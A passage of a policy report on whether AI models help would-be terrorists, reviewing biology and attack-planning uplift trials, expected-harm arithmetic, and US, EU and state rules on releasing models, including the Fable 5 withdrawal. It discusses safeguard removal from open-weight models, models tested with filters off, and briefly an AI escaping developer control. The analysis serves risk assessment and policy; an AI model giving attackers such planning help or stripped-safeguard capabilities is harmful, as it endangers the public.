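where N is the number of attempts, p is the average chance of success and h is the average harm per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt 100 attacks a year, 10 percent succeed and each success kills four people. The expected toll is 40 deaths.

AI could raise or lower each of the three factors. A chatbot could raise N by encouraging angry people, or lower it by talking them out of violence. Good advice would raise p, while wrong advice, or a conversation that leads police to the plotter, would lower it. Help with choosing a time and place could raise h. If AI increased attempts to 120, the success rate to 12 percent and deaths per success to 4.4, expected deaths would rise by 58 percent, to about 63, even though no factor rose by more than 20 percent.

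The factors also affect each other. Suppose AI instead drew in another 100 people, each with a 2 percent chance of success. The average success rate would fall from 10 to 6 percent, but the expected toll would rise from 40 to 48. Police who saw a growing share of plots fail could wrongly conclude that AI was making no difference.

Trials of how much AI helps people with weapons measure p, the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, or more often they measure success at some step towards an attack. They do not measure N, the number of people who attempt one, because researchers could not ethically give chatbots to half of a group of angry people and see who became violent.

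### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the models' safety filters off.

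The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a well-equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus) together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

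Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76 percent of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence. That is not the same as evidence that AI doesn't help, as a rough calculation shows:

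- Difference: 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points
- 95 percent interval: −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −8.8 to +6.1 points

The interval includes zero, so AI may have had no effect. It also includes an increase of about six points, which would nearly double the success rate, from 6.6 percent to 12.7 percent. The lower end would imply a success rate below zero, because this simple method is crude when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues report a ratio with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which allows for somewhat more than a doubling.

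The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate.

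### Progress on single steps

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, which makes those results more informative.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82 percent | 78 percent |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69 percent | 55 percent |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 percent | 18 percent |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18 percent | 12 percent |
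| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10 percent | 7 percent |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the sequence, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

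The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead, and the 21 leads are not separate pieces of evidence. It is still reasonable to think that AI helped people get started and make progress. The trial stopped after eight weeks, so it is unknown whether that help would eventually have produced more complete successes.

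The few people who completed everything may have been unusually capable. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing a virus, only 2 or 3 percent of each group would have done both. At least 5 percent of each group did, so success seems to have been concentrated in a few capable people. How much AI helps such people may matter more for terrorism than how much it helps the average beginner, but the trial had too few of them to measure this.

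Participants' experiences suggest why the benefits of AI were limited. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, but those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

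Experts had expected much more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, apparently because people who know a technique well find it hard to imagine how a beginner will fail at it.

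### Work on a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), reached a very different result with models of the same generation. In this study, 57 people with little biology experience answered difficult questions or solved design problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On three of the four tests that human experts had also taken, beginners with AI scored higher than experts who had only the internet.

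The headline figure, that AI made people 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two success rates is closer to 3.5, which is still a large effect. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

The models alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them. A person can do well on such tests by passing on the model's answer, but in a laboratory they also have to follow the instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the two studies.

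AI provided no measurable benefit on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem. Participants without AI scored 58 percent, and those with AI scored 53 percent. The researchers think AI lost most of its advantage because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. However, they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding and selecting published information, so AI would help a group less if it already had the right document.

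*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, whose result fell between these two. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

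Everyone who failed got some advice from an expert and a second attempt. One more person in each group then succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without it, though the paper gives the second figure as three. The pilot was more useful for showing how people work with AI. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how AI helps or misleads people instead of trying to reach statistical significance.

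By mid-2026 researchers and companies had run at least 11 trials of AI's effect on people's abilities in biology. Together, they suggest that AI helps beginners considerably with answering questions, somewhat with writing plans and modestly, if at all, with laboratory work. People with more training may gain more. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy when they used AI, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. None of the 11 trials tested experts in a laboratory.

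### Newer trials of attack planning

In two later trials, volunteers wrote plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, by Amazon and the security firm Nemesys Insights. Its 527 participants had little or no training in the relevant science and received detailed profiles of imaginary attackers. In three of the four scenarios, the attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants used a search engine, some used an unreleased Amazon model, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

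Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard, and biological plans improved the least. For each type of weapon, 35 to 49 people wrote new plans with the model and about 90 wrote them without it. Because these groups were fairly small and the standard is strict, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Amazon then trained the model to resist giving the kinds of help that had mattered, updated its filters and repeated the test. The model no longer produced a material improvement.

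The experts graded how likely each plan was to work. This is difficult because few people have tried anything similar, and no terrorist has carried out a radiological attack that the experts could compare the plans with. Their grades are better evidence that AI improved the plans than of how many would have succeeded.

The other trial, in November 2026, compared two open-weight models. Before publishing the weights of its Beam model, the US developer Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historic pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's combined total.

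Reflection concluded that neither model offers such people material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because everyone in it used AI. It is better suited to Reflection's narrower question of whether Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already download, but with ten people per group it could detect only a very large difference. The high scorer is also a reason for caution, since a model that helps one beginner in ten a lot could matter more than one that helps everybody slightly.

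| Trial | People | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2 percent completed all core tasks with AI, 6.6 percent without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and design problems | Internet only | Over 17 percent accuracy with AI, about 5 percent without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory work | Internet only | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
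| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | Internet only | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Written plan for making a virus | Another open-weight model | Median score of zero in both groups |

### Why better evidence is hard to get

Real attacks would be the best evidence, but they are too rare to reveal a modest change. Suppose a country has 50 attempts a year, of which 20 percent succeed, and AI raises the success rate to 25 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 1,100 attempts from before AI and 1,100 from after it, or 22 years of each. Policing, wars and the models would change many times in that period. Chemical and biological attacks are far too rare for this method to ever work.

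Trials produce data faster, but their volunteers work under different conditions from terrorists. Active Site's participants were paid by the hour, worked only in four-hour sessions, and could not study at home or ask a friend for help. A determined attacker could work without these limits for years. On the other hand, the volunteers had a safe, stocked laboratory and nobody was looking for them. A real attacker has to obtain equipment without attracting attention, and many plots fail at that stage. It is therefore unclear whether these trials overstate or understate how much AI would help a terrorist.

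Experts could also be more dangerous than novices with the same tool. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists are likely to gain mainly speed and help with problems. Experts are hard to study because they are scarce and expensive, and they differ so much from one another that two small groups may not be comparable.

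In June 2026 Anthropic published an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, designed a defence against a crop disease on paper using its Mythos 5 model. Two of the three teams without expertise in plant disease did better than all three teams that had it. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but the exercise does not measure how much the model helped, because every team used it and the time saved is an estimate. In a separate trial, teams using the same model planned a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

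Researchers cannot ethically test the most realistic tasks. Active Site used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself and is simpler to make than influenza. Scale AI, which ran the computer study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, kept it digital to limit potential harm. Amazon's researchers could not let anyone carry out a plan. Safe substitutes have to differ more from the real task as the ability being tested becomes more dangerous, so measurement is least reliable where mistakes would do the most harm.

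Keeping AI out of the comparison group is also becoming harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Four of Active Site's 76 internet-only participants admitted using AI occasionally, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. Researchers can block AI summaries, but then they are comparing AI with a version of the internet that ordinary people no longer use. This comparison measures how much AI as a whole has added rather than how much one more model would add.

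### Results that arrive after the next model

Active Site held its last session on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared 180 days later, on February 18, 2026. In that time, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks or so and Opus 4.1 for only the last few days, so the result reflects a mixture of models, most of them from the first half of 2025.

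Models have since improved at biology tests. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 41 percent on a test that covers practical work with dangerous human pathogens. In November 2026, Reflection ran a later version of the test on 13 open-weight models, which scored between 48 and 61 percent. Experts scored about 31 percent on questions chosen to suit their knowledge. Today's models would therefore probably make fewer of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants. But the models of 2025 already did well on such tests without helping many beginners finish the laboratory work, so the new scores do not measure how much more today's models would help them.

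Long trials are unusual partly because they take so much work. A METR researcher who helped run Active Site's trial wrote that it needed four people's full attention for more than a year and cost $1.9 million (METR, 2026). That is a small sum for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and the researcher considers skilled staff scarcer than money. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared seven leading developers in July 2025 and listed a trial with human participants for only one of them, Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people. It did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial.

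The researcher does not think companies can run such a trial for every release, and instead proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each model predict what people can do with it. This would work reasonably well for closed models, because a developer that learned of a problem could still strengthen the safeguards. It would be much less useful for open-weight models, because people would have had months to download the weights before the results came out.

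Amazon's trial shows that a company can complete a large study before release, at least when the task is to write a plan over a day or two. Laboratory trials take weeks however quickly the researchers work, because cells have to grow and DNA has to be assembled. Faster releases therefore affect laboratory trials more than tests of written plans, and laboratory trials come closest to measuring whether someone could make a weapon.

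### From biology to guns and bombs

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of how much AI helps people prepare a conventional attack. Tech Against Terrorism compared models' answers with web searches, but did not test what people could do with them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a check by the developers that included explosives, but it too examined only text. The best controlled evidence therefore comes from research on unconventional attacks, which account for almost none of the terrorism that occurs.

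The biology results are a poor guide to the simplest attacks. Uplift can't exceed 1 − p₀, because the chance of success can't exceed 100 percent. If someone has a 90 percent chance of injuring a stranger with a knife without AI, even the best AI advice could add only ten percentage points. AI could still increase the number of such attacks or the deaths in each one, but a trial that only counts successes and failures wouldn't measure either effect.

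Bombs and armed drones are a closer match, since building them takes physical skill and many attempts fail. AI might help more with these than it did with the whole virus sequence, because there are fewer stages at which a beginner can go wrong. Growing human cells may be a better comparison, since more than half of the participants could do it without AI and the AI group had its largest lead there. Using that 14-point lead as an estimate for bomb-making would still be guesswork, because someone who spoils a batch of cells can start again, but someone who makes a mistake with explosives may be killed or attract the police.

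The logistics part of Amazon's trial is probably more relevant. Separate experts on terrorism and crime graded how well each plan handled practical matters such as avoiding detection. In the chemical scenario, AI did not improve the science, but it improved the practical side of existing plans almost enough to meet Amazon's standard. Many of these practical problems are common to all kinds of attack, so the result weakly supports Brobst's view that AI could rescue conventional plots from poor planning. However, it comes from a single comparison among dozens.

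Researchers could test some of these claims without involving weapons. To examine Brobst's example of the captured machine gun, they could ask volunteers to repair an unfamiliar pump using a manual in a language they can't read. One group would also have a chatbot, another an ordinary translation program, and a third only the manual. If the chatbot group did no better than the translation group, AI would add little to older software in such cases. The test would also be cheap enough to repeat whenever a much stronger model came out.

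### What follows from weak evidence

The laboratory results give some support to people who conclude that the risk is low, but how much depends on the size of the effect being considered. A trial like Active Site's would find no significant benefit about 95 percent of the time if AI had no effect, and 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds of success. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should, after seeing such a result, raise the chance of no effect from 50 percent to about 60 percent. If the alternative were a tripling of the odds, the chance of no effect would rise to about 78 percent.

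After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine that a future trial found a 25 percent success rate with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate for that scenario was 0.7 percent, so they thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk. This is sensible if an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and a reason to kill, none of which the trial measured.

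A small uplift can still create a large risk. If a biological attack would kill 100,000 people, raising an attacker's chance of success from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 adds 100 expected deaths per attempt. No laboratory trial will ever be large enough to rule out every uplift worth worrying about. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase in this example, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group, over 300 times as many as Active Site had.

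For the same reason, being unable to rule out a small uplift from AI is a poor argument for caution. Nobody could rule out an equally small uplift from search engines, university courses or online videos, and few people would restrict those. To justify a precaution, its supporters need to explain plausibly how AI would help an attacker, roughly estimate N, p and h, and compare the risk with the precaution's drawbacks.

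Filtering a narrow range of virology questions is justified because AI clearly helps beginners with the knowledge involved in making biological weapons, the harm could be enormous, and the filter inconveniences few users. Anthropic was not sure that Mythos 5 could significantly help beginners make such weapons but applied stricter safeguards anyway. That was reasonable, but the decision is not evidence that the model had this ability.

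The argument for acting before evidence is available is weaker for conventional attacks. They happen often enough for investigators to learn from individual cases, and one attack rarely kills more than a few hundred people, so a developer that notices its closed model helping attackers can respond before the total harm becomes very large. But precautions that barely affect legitimate users need little evidence to justify them. For example, a developer can decide without running a trial that its model should refuse to help someone who has just announced a plan to commit mass murder.

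## What release rules exist and what each side would change

No US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. American developers face a federal review that is officially voluntary and state laws that mostly require them to publish safety plans and report incidents. They must also follow European law if they offer their models in Europe. These rules focus on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a developer could comply with nearly all of them while releasing a model that readily helps people plan shootings.

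### The federal review in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the federal review. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get the model before the public.

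Thirty days is longer than any outside tester is known to have had with a model since 2024. But the order mentions neither terrorism nor biological weapons, so it gives officials no reason to spend any of that time checking how a model responds to someone planning a bombing.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests for a wider range of dangers under separate agreements with developers. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI examines cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so its tests do not necessarily show how reliably the public versions refuse harmful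 requests.

The public sees little of this work. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. CAISI still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute in July, so the pause apparently did not cover reports on a Chinese model already in public use.

### Why open-weight models were left out

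The White House showed its finished framework to AI companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

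The exemption may not have lasted. At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). About a week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the framework would cover open-weight models once they matched the leading models. The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News), so outsiders cannot check whether it made the change.

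One practical argument for the exemption is that the framework depends on developers' cooperation. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese families of open models. This explains why the framework would not reach Moonshot, Kimi's developer, but it doesn't justify exempting American developers such as Reflection, which could hand over a model as easily as OpenAI can.

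Officials could also point out that open models trail closed ones by several months, so the government will usually have already tested a closed model of similar ability. Those tests would give it a rough idea of what the open model can do, but not of how well the model refuses harmful requests or how much ability remains when someone removes the refusals.

### Duties in Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take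 effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Open-weight models | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Excluded in August 2026 | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access | No duties known |
| EU AI Act | Exempt from some paperwork, but not from the duties for systemic risk | Developers must test the model and reduce systemic risks | Developers must report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them or order a recall |
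| California | Included | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers a report on each new model | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York | Included | Large developers must publish a safety plan | Developers must report incidents within 72 hours |

The European and state laws treat large open-weight models much like closed ones, while the federal framework does not cover such models. None requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, although the European Commission can act against a model afterwards.

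California's definition of a catastrophic risk, for example, covers only some terrorist attacks that involve AI. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or violent crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. If a man bombed a stadium using a chatbot's plan and killed 100 people, the attack would not qualify, because he would have carried it out himself with a conventional weapon.

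The same law's definition excludes information that people could find in a similar form without AI. This is a crude test of marginal uplift. A court would have to decide, for example, whether a plan like those GAO obtained is in "similar form" to the scattered facts behind it.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks to public safety. A careful developer could include bombings and shootings among these, but the code does not list them, and a small attack would hardly count as a systemic risk.

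### What the Fable 5 withdrawal showed

The US government used export controls, rather than the voluntary framework, for its strongest action against a model so far. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department barred anyone without US citizenship from using Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic restored access 19 days later, once officials approved its new filter.

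Moonshot could have withdrawn Kimi K3 in the same way only before it published the weights. After that, no order to Moonshot could have fixed the copies on other people's machines. US export rules also generally exempt software that its maker has already published, so the legal tool that Washington used on Fable 5 loses most of its force once a model's weights are published.

A government can still take limited steps against a published model, such as pressing hosting sites to remove the files or forbidding companies to use it. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that an American ban on Chinese models would not reduce the danger, because people in other countries could still use them. That is true of hackers abroad, but a ban might do slightly more against an American who plans an attack alone and doesn't know where else to find such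 a model.

The Fable 5 case gives more reason for optimism about controlling AI models than about preventing terrorism. The government acted because of help with hacking, and its order distinguished users by citizenship rather than intent. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American planning to attack an American target could have kept using the model.

Critics object to how the government used its power more than to the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic had more to do with it than the model did. It still agreed with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

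### How voluntary the system is

Less than two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, said such a process should not become the long-term default, and got clearance for a general launch on July 8.

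The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer can now treat a White House request as optional. The executive order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement, and Just Security notes that a compulsory system would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The government therefore has considerable, mostly unwritten influence over American developers of closed models, but hardly any over a Chinese company that publishes weights.

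Someone worried mainly about open release would want nearly the opposite. But the review does suit someone worried about speed, because it gives officials a reason to delay the most capable closed models.

### Proposals and the premises behind them

Most proposals come from people who think fast and open release creates new risks, but each proposal depends on only part of their argument. Someone who rejects the forecast of more frequent attacks can still support a particular test.

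| Proposal | Premise it depends on | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum testing period | Competition leaves too little time, and more time would reveal faults that terrorists could use | The EU code's 20 business days |
| Terrorism as a test category of its own | Safeguards fail because developers test for other things | OpenAI's tests for extremism and violence |
| Trying to remove safeguards before publishing weights | Nobody can recall the weights, and a stripped model gives useful help | Tests of gpt-oss and Apertus |
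| Duties on companies that host open models | Most attackers cannot run a large model privately | Download sites' moderation |
| Tiered release | Early users find important faults, and the developer acts on them | Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 |
| Threat-actor profiles | Uplift differs greatly from one attacker to another | Amazon's imaginary attackers |
| Tests against organised, persistent users | Groups share methods and keep trying after a refusal | GAO's covert tests, on a small scale |
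| Cooperation with police | Plotters use services that keep records | Anthropic's agreement to report malicious activity |

Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer to run separate tests for terrorist misuse, because reviews of cyber and CBRN risks miss much of it. Terrorism specialists would write and publish the tests, and would score whether a model helps separately from how good its help is. This proposal is the easiest to justify because it doesn't depend on a forecast of attacks, and the uneven refusals in the pilot suggest that developers' own tests miss some topics. The specialists should keep the exact questions secret, but they could publish the categories and grading rules.

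Tech Against Terrorism also wants developers to try to remove their own model's safeguards before publishing its weights, and to disclose the results. Outsiders already strip safeguards from open models routinely, so this test would reveal little unless the developer also measures what the model can do without them. The Apertus team did this and found little cause for concern. A developer that found its model could give serious help with a biological weapon would have a strong reason to keep the weights private, and Tech Against Terrorism accepts that a limited release, or none, may then be the right response.

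Many people who value open models highly could support such a rule because it would leave most releases alone. The hard part is choosing the threshold. Comparing each new model with existing open ones would let the risk rise gradually, but comparing it with a web search might lead regulators to block a model that added nothing to the existing danger.

Hosting duties would apply to download sites that store model files, hosting companies that run models for customers, and data centres that rent chips to people who run models themselves. Tech Against Terrorism thinks hosting companies are especially well placed to check who is running stripped models on a large scale. Such checks would be most useful for the largest models, which few attackers could run at home, but would not catch someone running a small model on a laptop. They would also cover foreign models such as Kimi K3, since a stripped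 copy needs a data centre no matter who trained it. However, a host in a country with lax rules could ignore the duty.

Tiered release gives a developer time to find faults while it can still fix them. For an open-weight model, the early stages help only if a bad result can stop the developer from publishing the weights, and the British and American findings on Kimi K3 did not stop Moonshot from publishing them. A rule could require a developer to wait for an outside assessment before release and to explain publicly any decision to go ahead.

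Zhang's threat-actor profiles address a different weakness: test results seldom specify whom a model would help. A profile could set out an attacker's training, money, equipment and time. For example, a teenager with a laptop could run only small models, while an insurgent group with outside funding might rent enough chips to run Kimi K3. Developers could then test the plausible combinations of model and attacker. However, they might prepare only for attackers they had thought of, and few people would have profiled Boko Haram's AI units before former members described them.

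Juelich wants models tested against organised groups. A developer could do this by having a trained team try to misuse the model for weeks and recording whether its account monitoring detected the team. This is one of the few proposals for which a longer testing period would clearly help.

Sceptics have less reason to propose release rules, since they doubt that models add much to what terrorists can do. Their position fits best with NTIA's 2024 advice to gather evidence on open-weight models first and compel audits only if appropriate. Most of the evidence added since then is about how models behave in tests. In keeping with their view, sceptics could ask governments to fund trials and case reviews before imposing any duty that delays a release.

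### Cooperation with police

After the Fable 5 withdrawal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to notify the government of malicious activity. Some attackers leave a record with a company beforehand, as Chail did in thousands of messages and the Las Vegas bomber did in his questions to ChatGPT, but investigators found those records too late to prevent anything.

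Acting on such records in time is difficult because so few users are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning attacks. A filter that catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be a plotter.

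Human reviewers could discard most of the false alarms, but they would have to read private conversations, many of them with novelists, students and people in distress. If users came to expect this, some would stop confiding in services that might have talked them out of violence, and the most cautious plotters would move to private models. A narrow duty to report would avoid much of this harm if, for example, it covered users who have named a target and begun preparing but not those who are only talking angrily. California's law requires developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical incident puts lives in immediate danger, but its definition of an incident does not cover an ordinary user planning a stabbing.

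### Other objections

The proposals differ widely in cost. A developer can ask a model several hundred standard questions for very little money, but a university group that trains an open model could not afford a laboratory trial like Active Site's. This is a good reason to tie expensive duties to a model's abilities.

The burden of delay is harder to estimate. A 30-day review takes up more than two-fifths of a ten-week release interval, though a company can build its next model in the meantime. Secrecy adds to the burden, and Semafor reports industry concern that firms the White House did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Customers may still force those firms to take part. One software executive told PYMNTS, in *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, that once a single bank asks whether a model went through federal testing, every supplier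 will face the same question.

If developers had to withhold the weights of their strongest models, open models would lose some of their value, mainly for safety researchers and organisations that need a leading model under their own control. A blanket ban on publishing weights would also remove small models and would improve security very little.

Foreign developers are the most serious problem for any national rule. If the United States alone had required tests before publication, Moonshot could still have released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that the model completed one simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. The rule would have burdened American developers while doing little to hinder attackers. But Moonshot did filter hacking material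 out of the model before publishing it, so Chinese companies are not indifferent to the risk, and the EU's rules apply to them if they want European customers.

Some people worry more about how the government would use its power over releases than about the models themselves. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly choose political allies as trusted partners, or hold back one company's model to favour a competitor. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with disclosure rules and court review. Those limits would make the power slower to use, and the delay would matter more for an open-weight model days from publication than for a closed one.

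Finally, sceptics would rather see the money spent on ordinary counterterrorism. This objection is strongest against proposals that take up police time. If officers spent one hour on each of the 100,000 false reports in the example above, the work would take about 60 of them a full year, which they could otherwise have spent watching known extremists.
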